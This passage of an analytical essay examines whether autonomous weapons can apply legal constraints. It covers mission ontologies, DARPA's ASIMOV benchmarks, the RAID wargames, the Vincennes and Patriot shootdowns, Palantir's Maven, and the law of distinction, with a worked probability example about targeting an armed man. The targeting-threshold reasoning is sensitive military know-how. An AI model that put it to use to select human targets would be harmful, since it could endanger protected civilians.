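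Software then converts the mission into OWL so that planners can examine it with reasoners and queries. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the aim is to confirm that orders are coherent, precise, unambiguous and free of internal contradictions. Planners can check, for instance, whether a possible outcome of a phase has no next step, or whether the mission includes a goal that none of its vehicles can carry out.

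*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) explains the two properties on which the check largely relies. *canExecute* links a vehicle to the goals it can complete, and *canIdentify* links it to the constraints whose imminent violation it can recognise. If an order includes the constraint "do not fire on hospital ships" and *canIdentify* links no vehicle on the mission to it, the check can show this before launch. The governor has no comparable test, so it would load the constraint and wait for an assertion that its sensors might never produce.

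But *canIdentify* is a statement that someone types in. If an engineer replaces a drone's camera with a cheaper one that can't make out a red cross at dusk, the statement stays in the file and the mission still passes. Brutzman and colleagues leave the meaning of each constraint, including the signs that a violation is near, outside the model, for developers and commanders to describe in text and diagrams. They also explicitly assume that a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent violation. Their proofs that a mission will comply with its constraints depend on that assumption, much as the governor depends on D.

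The team also had trouble with how OWL handles missing facts. If an axiom says that every mission has a vehicle and the order names none, an OWL reasoner infers that some unnamed vehicle exists and doesn't report an error. Brutzman and colleagues were therefore exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data has the required form, which can report the vehicle as missing. Such a closed-world check, which treats anything unstated as absent, suits an order because a staff writes all of it. It wouldn't suit data about the sea around the ship, where something unrecorded may still be present.

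### Four missions and a false warship

Brutzman and colleagues worked through four naval missions of increasing difficulty. In the first, an unmanned craft follows a sailor who has fallen overboard. In the second, it tracks a distant lifeboat. In the third, it defends a merchant ship from pirates, first by warning them and then, if a human commander agrees, by using lethal force.

In the fourth scenario, the most interesting for weapon constraints, an enemy places a transmitter on a hospital ship so that it gives off a warship's signals. In one version, a swarm of robots detects the signals and fires at once, which Brutzman and colleagues describe as a war crime. In the other, the mission order also requires the robots to classify the contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown and compare the signals with other evidence. A human must then confirm the classification and authorise force. The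 robots hold their fire, report the threat and search for the real enemy.

In this example, the ontology only ensures that the order includes the identification step. Recognizing that the ship is a hospital ship depends on comparing the evidence, or on a person noticing something odd. If the supervisor's screen shows only "warship radar" and a position, the supervisor has to decide using the same wrong picture as the robots.

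Brutzman and colleagues designed their method for places where communications fail, so it allows human authorisation either in real time or in advance, stored in the vehicle's memory. As with the approval of a whole type of launcher, what an advance authorisation covers depends on a later identification, but here there may be no human who sees that identification.

The tests covered the method's logic. The project posted mission files, queries and simulations online for all four missions, but Brutzman and colleagues wrote that every mission still needed to be demonstrated, including the semantic check of its ethical constraints. They propose that unmanned craft should qualify for harder missions step by step, as sailors do. A craft at the top level would be able to operate against an enemy who uses deception. Showing that ability would test *canIdentify* much better than a typed statement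 does.

### ASIMOV and the difficulty of a scenario

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme on how to test whether a system can keep to its constraints. Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV, seeks numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) named seven contractors and stressed that the programme isn't building weapons or designing algorithms for them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, reports that the programme lasts 24 months, in two phases.

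One of the contractors, the software company Kitware (2024), announced a $3.9 million contract and a team that includes Duality AI, Charles River Analytics and the University of Pennsylvania. In May 2026, researchers from those organisations published *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which contains the most detailed results from this work so far. They tested a simulated drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks it as a target.

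One proposal breaks five broad principles, such as "reliable" and "governable", into 135 things a simulator can measure. Each measurement has a table of factors that make the task harder. For recognising vehicles, the example table rates the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude on a scale from 10 to 100. Light rain might rate 20 and a high altitude above 50. A simulator run's difficulty is the lowest of these ratings, 20 in this case, because finding a truck in light rain doesn't show that the drone could find one in a storm.

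This is a sensible way to avoid overstating what a test has shown. But all four factors measure how hard the vehicle is to see. A funeral viewed from low altitude at noon on a clear day would get the lowest possible rating, even though anyone would find it hard to decide whether to attack it. Other parts of the benchmark vary the number of civilians and their distance from the target, which is closer to an ethical difficulty but is still a problem of counting and measuring.

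A buyer who looks only at the combined score can also end up preferring a drone that failed a measurement to one that passed it. Suppose a drone passes one measurement with a difficulty of 30 and another with a difficulty of 80. Its combined score is 30, with a confidence of 100%. If it fails the easier measurement, that measurement is dropped, and the combined score rises to 80, with a confidence of 50%.

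Diller and colleagues ran the drone in 215 simulated configurations. It did well at classifying civilians and enemies, detecting objects and completing its mission. But it had low confidence scores for refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy configurations, and the researchers conclude that it should not operate where bystanders are likely.

In the cemetery example, the rule exists but the fact it depends on may be missing. This drone had no rule about bystanders, so it marked targets beside people it had correctly classified as bystanders. Its conditions for engaging a target all concerned the target itself: a confident detection, several views from different angles and a label that stayed the same from frame to frame. A constraint like the governor's, with "near a bystander" in place of "near a cultural landmark", would probably have prevented much of this. That is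 a fair argument for having such constraints when the picture contains the facts they need.

The benchmark can also help testers tell whether a drone's mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the battlefield or from one that isn't rich enough. A tester can replace the output of the drone's vision software with the simulator's true labels. If the drone then behaves properly, its earlier mistakes came from misidentifying things. If it still marks targets next to civilians, more accurate vision won't fix the problem. But like any test that compares labels, this one can't reveal a category that the simulator lacks.

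A benchmark that measures several kinds of harm also has to weight them. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) study how software could set the weights automatically during large numbers of simulations. They work at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor. They assume that acceptable measures of the ethical consequences already exist, and they leave the final choice of plan to a human commander. They hold that a measure should count for more when it distinguishes better between the options, so casualties would get less weight if they were high in every scenario. That can help to rank the plans on offer, but it hides the possibility that all of them kill too many people.

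One of their formulas works against the premise. With two plans and two measures, it gives a weight of 0.78 to a measure whose variance is 0.10 under both plans, and only 0.22 to the measure that distinguishes the plans, with variances of 0.19 and 0.01.

Arkin has returned to the problem with Wagner and other colleagues from Penn State and from Lockheed Martin, also an ASIMOV contractor. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from the claim that a weapon acts ethically and breaks it into smaller claims that a simulator can provide evidence for. The result is a number for legal compliance, where 0 means illegal and 1 means the minimum a military lawyer would accept, plus optional letters for going further. An A stands for taking extra care to spare civilians, and a B stands for honour, which means avoiding attacks that may be legal but that a decent soldier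 would refuse to make. An attack on a funeral might be one of these, but to test for it, the simulator would have to represent a funeral and the drone would have to recognise it.

Arkin and colleagues use the governor's 2009 convoy scenario as their test case. It begins after the drone has "encountered and discriminated" the enemy vehicles. The planned simulations would measure target sensing separately, but they report no scores for it yet.

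## How well does automated situation assessment work?

A tester can score an object tracker by driving a truck fitted with a satellite-navigation receiver and comparing the recorded positions with the tracker's estimates. Situation assessment is harder to score because its output may be a claim such as "these two groups are cooperating", and often nobody outside the groups knows whether that is true. The enemy also has a reason to mislead the software.

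### Testing against the truth and against experts

Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describe two ways to validate a fusion system, meaning to show that it is good enough for its job. One compares its estimate with the true state of the world. If S is the true state and S′ is the estimate, the system passes when

> P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

Here δ is the largest acceptable error and θ is the lowest acceptable probability of staying within it. If δ is 50 metres and θ is 0.9, the system has to locate things to within 50 metres of their true positions more than nine times in ten.

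Kott and Milks find this unsatisfactory because the score depends on how well the enemy deceives and how good the sensors are, since both affect the data that reaches the software. The same program might pass against an enemy who parks launchers in the open and fail against one who hides them in barns and leaves inflatable decoys outside.

Their alternative gives the same reports to the software and to an accepted standard, such as a group of experienced officers. If the officers' estimate is S″, the system passes when

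> P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

The software has to be closer to the truth than the officers are, often enough. Kott and Milks argue that the difference between the software's error and the officers' error stays roughly constant whoever the deceiver is, provided that both draw similar conclusions from the same deceptive data.

If the two estimates are never more than 20 metres apart, their errors can't differ by more than 20 metres, even when a decoy has drawn both 500 metres from the true position. The comparison is therefore stable under deception only because it can't detect deception that shifts both estimates together.

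The proviso can also fail when an adversary uses deception. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) lists deceptive techniques for defeating algorithms among the ordinary conditions of modern operations. A pattern painted on a launcher might make an image classifier label it a bus, while a sergeant looking at the same picture would see a launcher. An inflatable launcher might fool the sergeant but not software that also has a heat reading.

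An engineer choosing between improving the software and buying better cameras needs to know how the software compares with expert officers. Someone deciding whether a weapon may act on the software's estimate needs to know how far the estimate is from the truth, tested against several kinds of deceiver, because a constraint on the weapon is subject to errors from the whole chain, including the cameras. Software can outperform the officers and still be too inaccurate for this purpose if the officers are usually wrong.

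### The RAID wargames

Kott and Milks take their worked example from Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), a DARPA programme that ran from 2004 to 2008. Its software was meant to estimate where the enemy was, what the enemy intended and where the enemy was bluffing during a battle. About every six months from 2004 to 2006, the team ran an experiment of 20 to 30 wargames on a combat simulator that the US Army already used.

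In a typical game, 18 four-man infantry teams and five armoured vehicles faced 20 three-man teams of insurgents in a city district two kilometres square. The infantry might have to protect certain buildings or rescue a downed aircrew. Retired officers played the insurgents and could do whatever they liked. A live commander led the infantry, with a staff of four in half the games and RAID instead in the other half.

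The insurgents' players weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, and in interviews afterwards they couldn't identify it. This kept the comparison fair, but it also prevented them from designing a deception specifically for RAID, as a real enemy with a captured copy of the software could.

In the first two experiments, held in 2005, both sides had complete and accurate information about the location, strength and movement of all forces, "much like a chess game" (Ownby and Kott, 2006, *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*). This made RAID's job easier than it would be in a real battle, because it didn't have to find the enemy. It only had to predict what the enemy would do over the next 30 minutes, which is a level 3 task.

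In later games, the commander started with accurate observations of only about 20% of the insurgents. He then received partial and sometimes wrong reports, such as a report of machine-gun fire from a window. RAID and the staff had to work out where the other insurgents were hiding.

| Measure | What the players knew | RAID | Staff of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average battle score, nine pairs of games | Everything | 75.5 | 72.3 |
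| Feints spotted, out of nine | Everything | 4 | 3 |
| Location error that 60% of estimates stayed within | Part of the picture | 76 m | 115 m |
| Share of estimates with a location error of 50 m or less | Part of the picture | 33.9% | 9.6% |

RAID was best at predicting positions. In the 2005 games, the staff's predictions of where the insurgents would go were on average twice as far off as RAID's. In some games, RAID predicted the movement of 19 of the 20 teams to within one building.

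The evidence that RAID helped to win battles is much weaker. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of the difference in scores at 81%, below the 95% researchers usually require. Over both experiments, RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs of games, and a fair coin would come up heads at least that often about 24% of the time. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores reflect its advice as well as its predictions. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that the difference in feints, four against three, is not significant.

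### What the location measure counts

Each estimate in the later games was a snapshot in which the software or the staff marked every suspected insurgent position. To score it, the analysts in effect drew equal circles around the marked positions and enlarged them until they contained half of the real insurgent positions. The radius of the circles was then the location error. Officers found the measure easy to understand because armies describe the accuracy of bombs and shells in a similar way.

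The 76-metre figure means that in 60% of RAID's snapshots, half of the insurgents were within 76 metres of some marked place. The other half could have been anywhere. Kott and Milks warn that counting 60% of the positions instead of half could lead to significantly different conclusions.

RAID had a large lead over the staff, but its results look less impressive in absolute terms. In about two-thirds of its snapshots, it failed to place half of the insurgents within 50 metres of their true positions, a distance that covers several houses in a dense city. A constraint that permitted attacks on the positions RAID marked would therefore often have permitted an attack on the wrong building.

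The measure also has no penalty for marking a place where there is no enemy. If ten insurgent teams are in ten buildings, a staff that marks ten places, each 100 metres off, gets an error of 100 metres. A program that scatters 40 marks across the district might have one within 40 metres of most teams and get a better score, although at least 30 of its marks are false. Nothing suggests that RAID worked this way, but Kott and Milks don't report how many false positions either side marked. The missing penalty matters more for weapons than for commanders, because a commander might respond to extra marks with more caution, while an armed drone may hit the building at each one.

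Timing may also have favoured the software. RAID logged its estimates for every minute of the game, while the staff, who were busy advising the commander, produced new ones about every 15 minutes. Insurgents on foot can cover several hundred metres in that time, so some of the staff's error may have come from outdated estimates rather than bad judgement.

The later results concern only where the insurgents were and how strong they were. The simulated city also contained civilians, some of whom the insurgents' players used as spies, and the battle score in the 2005 games included harm to civilians. But the location measure doesn't test whether RAID could distinguish civilians from fighters, or recognise someone who was wounded or trying to surrender. It doesn't score relations either, although Kott and Milks call the task level 2 fusion. RAID may have used relations to find hidden teams, but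 the analysts checked only the positions it estimated.

In a small 2005 test of RAID's ability to judge intent, some insurgent teams acted out an assigned mood, such as low morale. RAID and the staff generally identified the same demoralised teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game, RAID labelled a team on the commander's flank as cowardly. The commander left the flank unprotected and kept moving, and the team never attacked. The analysts could score these judgements because the players' instructions specified the moods. With a real militia, they would have no such instructions to check against, and the members themselves may not know whether they will fight.

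RAID went further than most prototypes. Kott and Milks report that the US Army was adopting it for its intelligence and command systems, and that a company commander used it from a vehicle during exercises with real soldiers at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. They give no accuracy figures for those exercises.

### The verdict of fusion researchers

Few situation assessment systems have had a published test as careful as RAID's. *Issues and Challenges in Situation Assessment* (Blasch, Kadar et al., 2006) reports a 2005 panel discussion among specialists on the state of level 2 fusion. It reproduces an assessment by the fusion researchers Hall and Llinas, who described the field as "dominated by prototypes", with "perfunctory" testing and no experience of scaling up to models for operational use. The panel wanted a standard set of measures for comparing systems.

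In 2008, another panel reviewed ten or more years of level 2 and level 3 systems. Kadar, Bosse and colleagues (2008) reported in *Results from Levels 2/3 Fusion Implementations* that questions remained about how to represent knowledge and reason with it under uncertainty. They added that nobody yet fully understood how the levels affect one another, two decades after the JDL defined them.

Later reviews mostly agree that automated situation assessment has had limited success. In *High Level Information Fusion (HLIF)*, Blasch, Lambert and colleagues (2012) call the lower levels of information fusion "well-vetted" compared with the higher ones. In the June 2023 issue of Perspectives on Information Fusion, Erik Blasch writes that after 25 years "there is no answer or solution to situation assessment". James Llinas writes in the same issue that researchers had well-thought-out ideas but had not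 turned them into integrated prototypes. In *Developing a Model for Simplified Higher Level Sensor Fusion*, Engle, Sarkani and Mazzuchi describe programmes that rely on fusion for situation or threat assessment as "less than successful".

Information fusion researchers have paid particularly little attention to deception. In *Knowing the Enemy, Dealing with Deception, and Situation/Threat Estimation*, Llinas and Sentz (2024) find relatively little work in the field on estimating an adversary's intentions and forecasting threats when both sides may be deceiving each other, although they find much relevant research in other fields. RAID had set out to solve this problem 20 years earlier.

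These verdicts carry some weight because they come from people who built the systems. But they are less independent than they look, since Blasch, Llinas and a few others co-wrote several of the papers, and most of the papers call for more research. None of the verdicts includes an error rate. Some good systems may also be missing from the literature, since developers of air-defence software typically keep its inner workings secret (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*).

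Koch (2024), chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, is more positive. He writes that software for combining sensor data, observers' reports and background information into comprehensive situation pictures already exists "in part". This is compatible with Blasch's verdict, because a picture can cover positions comprehensively but include almost no relations. Koch also wants such software to show users the gaps in its information, but doing so could not have improved a system's score on the location measure used in the RAID games.

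One reason Blasch gave for his conclusion in 2023 was that methods that learn from data "do not reason". That was a fair description of the image classifiers of the 2010s, but it doesn't fit the language models of 2026, so his conclusion should be tested again.

Llinas points out that if a situation changes faster than the sensors can observe it, or faster than anyone can respond, even a good estimate is out of date. He had not seen any fusion research that estimated how fast a situation changes. RAID took two minutes on average, and up to five, to compute a new prediction. That is fast enough for a two-hour infantry battle but not for air defence, where a crew may have a minute or two to decide.

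### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Air defence has the longest record of automated assessment in combat, and inquiries into its worst mistakes show which part of the process failed.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis system, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Admiral William Crowe, the head of the US armed forces, first said that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that the airliner had been climbing at 400 to 475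 miles per hour inside the corridor.

The ship's equipment had these facts, but Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, based on leaked findings, reported that sailors under the pressure of combat misread the radar data and gave the captain faulty information.

A similar error occurred with the identification signal. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Snopes reports that every console showed a Mode III code, which both military and civilian aircraft use, and that none showed a Mode II code, which is military. Yet the crew remembered a Mode II code. The usual explanation is that an operator had left the query equipment set to the range of the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

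The crew also called the airliner on emergency frequencies, four times on a military one and three times on a civilian one, and took its silence as a sign of aggression. They didn't try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner was most likely to answer.

The display made the altitude mistake more likely because operators had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing or diving. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays for approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Carlucci and Crowe attributed the mistakes to the pressure of combat rather than negligence, and the Navy disciplined nobody.

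In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the first mistake came from the software of the Patriot, an American air-defence system that classifies tracks automatically. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of how the aircraft was flying. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

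| Part of the process | Vincennes and the airliner | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The radar tracked the airliner correctly | The radar tracked a real aircraft, but its transponder didn't answer, probably because of a fault |
| Classification | The crew took an airliner for a fighter | The software took an aircraft for a missile |
| Display | Operators had to work out climb or descent for themselves | The screen showed a missile coming towards the battery |
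| Human decision | Operators reported a descent, and the captain fired | The crew had about a minute, poor links to other units and no training in spotting false alarms |

A person approved the shot in both cases. The Vincennes crew had misread correct data, and the Patriot crew had trusted a wrong label. Human approval helps only if the person has evidence independent of the label and enough time to use it.

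The Vincennes case is a good argument for automated checks. Software could have compared the report that the aircraft was diving with the track, which showed it climbing, and warned the captain. But it couldn't have identified the aircraft as an airliner, because the recorded speed, climb, position in an air corridor and transmitted code were all consistent with an airliner but didn't rule out a fighter.

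In the Patriot case, a constraint such as "fire only at missiles" would have permitted the shot, because it would have relied on the software's own label. The rarity of real missiles made the problem worse. A US Defense Science Board task force noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq made nine missile attacks. If software mistakes an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it raises about four false alarms in such a campaign. Even if it also detects all nine missiles, nearly a third of its missile labels are wrong.

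### Maven and the tests of current models

The best-known American system today is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a version of which NATO bought in 2025. It combines satellite images, drone video, tracks and intelligence reports on one map. It automatically picks out possible targets using image recognition and suggests which weapon could reach each one. Other functions only display what people have recorded, such as no-strike areas, so anything missing from those records is also missing from the map.

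The most useful public score for Maven concerns object recognition, at level 1. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer vision models probably do much better, but a higher score for recognising tanks wouldn't show whether the software can tell that a tank's crew is surrendering.

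Language models could help automated systems identify relations as well as objects. In 2019 Preece and Cerutti restated a common division of labour in which machines store, move and process large amounts of data, and humans contribute perception, social and cultural awareness, creativity and broad background knowledge. Current models have much of what this division reserved for humans. A model that combines a patrol's notes and a photograph with background knowledge about funerals could supply relations that older fusion software could not infer.

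Recent public tests of military AI tools have mostly measured how quickly and how well people plan with them, rather than how well the tools assess situations. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, programmers spent two weeks building AI agents for staff officers, who then tried them in simulated conflicts. The Air Force said the tools made the staff's decision-making seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

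The second experiment took place in July 2025. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes how researchers collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork, and concluded that AI can speed up decisions while people stay at the centre of the process. DefenseScoop, which watched part of the event, reports that the tools also gave operators a more complete view of the battlespace, though a more complete view can still be wrong. A third experiment followed in September 2025. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* again lists its aims as shorter decision times and more options for the people in charge.

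Breaking Defense (2026) describes a more direct comparison with humans, in which AI tools from six companies competed against military planners. The planners normally work with real performance data on classified networks, but certifying new software for those networks can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations of the data. The planners were unfamiliar with these approximations, but the AI tools had no military education or experience. Both sides received the same briefing before the game.

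That makes the planning contest fair, but a briefing is already someone else's situation assessment. The 2005 RAID games had the same limitation, because the software received every enemy position. Public scores are much harder to find for the step before the briefing, in which a model has to use raw and partly false reports to work out who is where and what they are doing.

RAID's later games would be a good basis for testing that step. A staff and a language model would receive the same patrol notes, photographs and intercepted messages, some of them planted by the enemy. The score would count false positions as well as missed ones. The testers could also ask questions that RAID's location measure didn't cover, such as whether the people in a building are civilians, and give credit for "unknown" when the reports don't contain enough evidence to answer. For half of the games, the enemy's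 players should know that they face a model and have time to practise against a copy. Otherwise the test would repeat the condition that most favoured RAID, in which the enemy doesn't know what it needs to deceive.

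## Does the picture contain what distinction requires?

Distinction depends on more than whether the people in a building are civilians. Maya Brehm sets out the other relevant facts in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for the British campaign group Article 36. Among the members of an organised armed group, an attacker may target only those who have a "continuous combat function". These fighters, as well as soldiers and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, gain protection once they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This happens when the enemy holds them, when wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave them defenceless, or when they clearly express an intention to surrender.

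The table breaks the rule into facts a weapon constraint would have to test, including two that can turn a civilian object into a military objective. The second column uses Steinberg's kinds of relation, and the fourth refers to JC3IEDM.

| Fact | Kind of relation | JDL level | Standard data field? | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a state's armed forces | Conventional | 2 | Partly (affiliation, person type) | Uniform, captured roster |
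| Combat function in an armed group | Functional | 2 | Affiliation only | Months of conduct, informants |
| Act likely to do enough harm | Physical (causal) | 3 | Partly (effects of an action) | The weapon and what it can reach |
| Act causes the harm directly | Causal and functional | 2 and 3 | No | The act's place in an operation |
| Act designed to help one side against the other | Functional, often cognitive | 2 | No | Messages, earlier acts |
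| Surrender | Cognitive | 2 | No status field | Raised hands, dropped weapon, radio call |
| Defenceless through wounds | Physical and functional | 1 and 2 | Physical condition | Posture, stillness, a medic's report |
| Use of an object | Functional | 2 | Usage code for facilities | People and goods going in and out |
| Purpose of an object (its intended use) | Cognitive | 3 | Only through a planned action | Captured plans, preparations |
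| Doubt about any of these | Between evidence and conclusion | 4 | Source grades only | Known error rates, gaps in coverage |

Some of these placements are debatable, but object assessment (level 1) alone would not meet the requirements of distinction under any of them. A camera that recognised every rifle, uniform and raised hand without error would provide evidence for many of the entries in the table but would be enough to settle very few.

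Doubt belongs at level 4 because it concerns the quality of the estimate. In its position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) explains that an unsure attacker must assess whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack. The treaty gives no percentage, so a designer has to pick one. If the threshold is 0.9 and the software's probabilities are sound, attacks made at the threshold will hit a protected person one time in ten.

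The facts also change at different speeds. A conscript belongs to an army for a year or more, a farmer may take a direct part in hostilities for an hour, and a soldier can become defenceless in a second. Nobody intervenes between the activation of an autonomous weapon and its strike, so the ICRC argues that commanders must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful. They can do that only for targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same until the strike. A constraint checked just before the strike could in principle account for later changes. But no database will contain a surrender that happened four seconds ago, so the weapon's own sensors would have to recognise it.

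### Direct participation in hostilities

The best-known test for direct participation comes from the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* of 2009. It has three criteria, and an act has to meet all of them, as Every Casualty Counts' *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill protected people or destroy protected property.
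- **Direct causation.** It causes that harm in one step, for example as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation.
- **Belligerent nexus.** It is specifically designed to support one party's military operations to the detriment of another.

Suppose a civilian drives a truckload of mortar shells. If the driver is taking them to a crew that is firing at a patrol, the delivery is part of a specific operation and probably meets all three criteria. If the driver is taking them to a depot for later use, the delivery does not meet the criterion of direct causation. The driver then keeps civilian protection, although the shells may still be a lawful target. A drone's camera would show the same truck in both cases. The drone could follow the truck to its destination, but by then the shells would have arrived.

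The third criterion can depend on facts that no camera records, such as a person's intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief means to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation in hostilities, and an attacker may target the thief while that participation lasts. The same theft does not count if the thief only means to sell the weapons for personal gain. Villagers who shoot at a party's soldiers also do not meet the criterion if they are using necessary and proportionate force to defend themselves against an unlawful attack.

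Lawyers also disagree about the test. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, defends the broader approach of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual and argues that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. Two allies could therefore agree on every fact about the driver and still disagree about whether their drones may attack, and software couldn't settle this by collecting more data. Each army would have to write its own version of the predicate, and an ally that received only the result, "direct participant", would not know which version had produced it.

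### Hostility codes and legal status

Because hostility codes don't record legal status, a constraint that relies on them can go wrong in both directions.

| Person | Likely code | May an attacker target this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy rifleman advancing on a patrol | Hostile | Yes |
| The same rifleman, now unconscious | Hostile, until someone changes it | No |
| Enemy soldier asleep in a barracks | Hostile | Yes |
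| Enemy army doctor treating the wounded | Hostile or suspect | No |
| Villager laying a mine for the enemy | Neutral, if nobody has reported it | Yes, while the act lasts |
| The same villager at home a week later | Suspect or hostile | No, unless the villager has joined the group in a combat role |

A rule that permits attacks on anyone coded "hostile" and no one else would permit an attack on an unconscious rifleman and forbid one on a villager laying a mine.

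None of the standard identities means "surrendered". An operator could change a surrendering soldier's identity to "neutral", which would keep weapons that attack only hostile targets from attacking the soldier. But a patrol that relied on that identity might not search the soldier for grenades. A separate field for legal status, with a reason and an expiry time, would be better. A status based on membership of the 4th Brigade could stand for months, whereas one based on laying a mine should expire within minutes unless somebody renews it.

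### An armed man beside a truck

A drone's camera shows a man with a rifle standing beside a pickup truck at dawn, in a district where an armed group operates. He may be a fighter, a guard at a grain store or a farmer worried about thieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every ten men who stand by trucks there at that hour, one is a fighter, two are guards and seven are farmers. Fighters and guards carry a visible rifle 90% of the time, and farmers 20% of the time. An intelligence unit then reports that the man has just telephoned a known commander of the group. In this example, 60% of fighters make such a call, as do 15% of guards, who may be paying for protection, and 5% of farmers.

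| Evidence | Fighter | Guard | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Rifle | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Rifle and phone call | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The rifle mostly shows that he is less likely to be a farmer. The calculation already assumes that the camera has identified the rifle with certainty, so a sharper image of it wouldn't change the result. Article 36 likewise argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make a person a valid target, even combined with the person's clothing, gestures and location.

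The phone call helps more because it is evidence of a relation between the man and the group. To raise the probability from 0.61 to 0.9, the software would need further independent evidence that is almost six times as likely to turn up for a fighter as for the other two. It would also need better grounds for the starting figures. Article 36 criticises American "signature strikes", in which people chose targets by patterns of behaviour without knowing the targets' identities, partly because such categories weakened the protection of civilian men of military age. A designer who gives every man of military age a higher starting probability of being a fighter builds that problem into the software.

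Even a certain label would not settle the matter:

- If the man belongs to the group but only cooks for it, he has no continuous combat function, so on the ICRC's reading he is a civilian. (A cook who is a soldier in a state's army is a lawful target.)
- If he guards a grain store against thieves, he is a civilian. If he guards the group's ammunition against an attack by the drone's side, he is probably taking a direct part in hostilities.
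- If he is a farmer waiting to shoot at a patrol, he can lose his protection for the length of the ambush.

A pickup truck is normally a civilian object, and it becomes a military objective only while the group uses it, or intends to use it, for something like carrying fighters to the front. If a designer avoids the problem of the man by letting the drone attack the truck, the drone needs information about how people use the truck, and the attack may still kill the man.

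On this evidence, a constraint with a threshold of 0.9 would block the attack, which is correct under the presumption of civilian status. It would also block many attacks on real fighters, because the drone often has no better evidence about them than about this man.

### Sharkey's objection

The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued in *Saying "No!" to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) that the law provides no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who do not belong to certain listed categories, such as the armed forces. It does not list features that a machine could detect, and soldiers have to rely on common sense.

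A negative definition is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the software doesn't have to detect civilians. It can require proof that a person is in one of the listed categories and treat everyone else as a civilian:

> Permit an attack on *x* only if *x* is known to be a combatant, an armed group's fighter or a direct participant, and *x* is known not to be *hors de combat*.

A closed-world check treats anything not recorded as false. This is dangerous when a hospital is missing from the record, because the check assumes no hospital is there. It is cautious when no record identifies a person as a combatant, because the check then treats that person as a civilian, as the presumption of civilian status does.

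But the rewritten rule still needs a way to establish the categories it lists, so most of Sharkey's objection still applies. In a war between two uniformed armies, a machine could fairly often establish membership from clothing, equipment and position. Against a militia without uniforms, it would need the sort of evidence that an informant provides after months in a village. The last clause, "known not to be *hors de combat*", is difficult to apply in either war. If it requires positive evidence, such as a soldier firing, the drone is not allowed to attack a soldier who is lying still behind a wall. If the programmer drops the requirement and assumes that everyone can fight unless the sensors show otherwise, every surrender or wound that the software fails to recognise can lead to an unlawful attack.

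### Guarini and Bello's objection

Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello (2012) argue in *Robotic Warfare* that distinction is difficult when fighters live among civilians and dress like them, because a soldier then often has to work out what people believe, want and fear to tell who is a fighter. They add, much as Steinberg did for situation assessment, that almost any knowledge may turn out to be relevant, so nobody can list in advance what the machine should consider.

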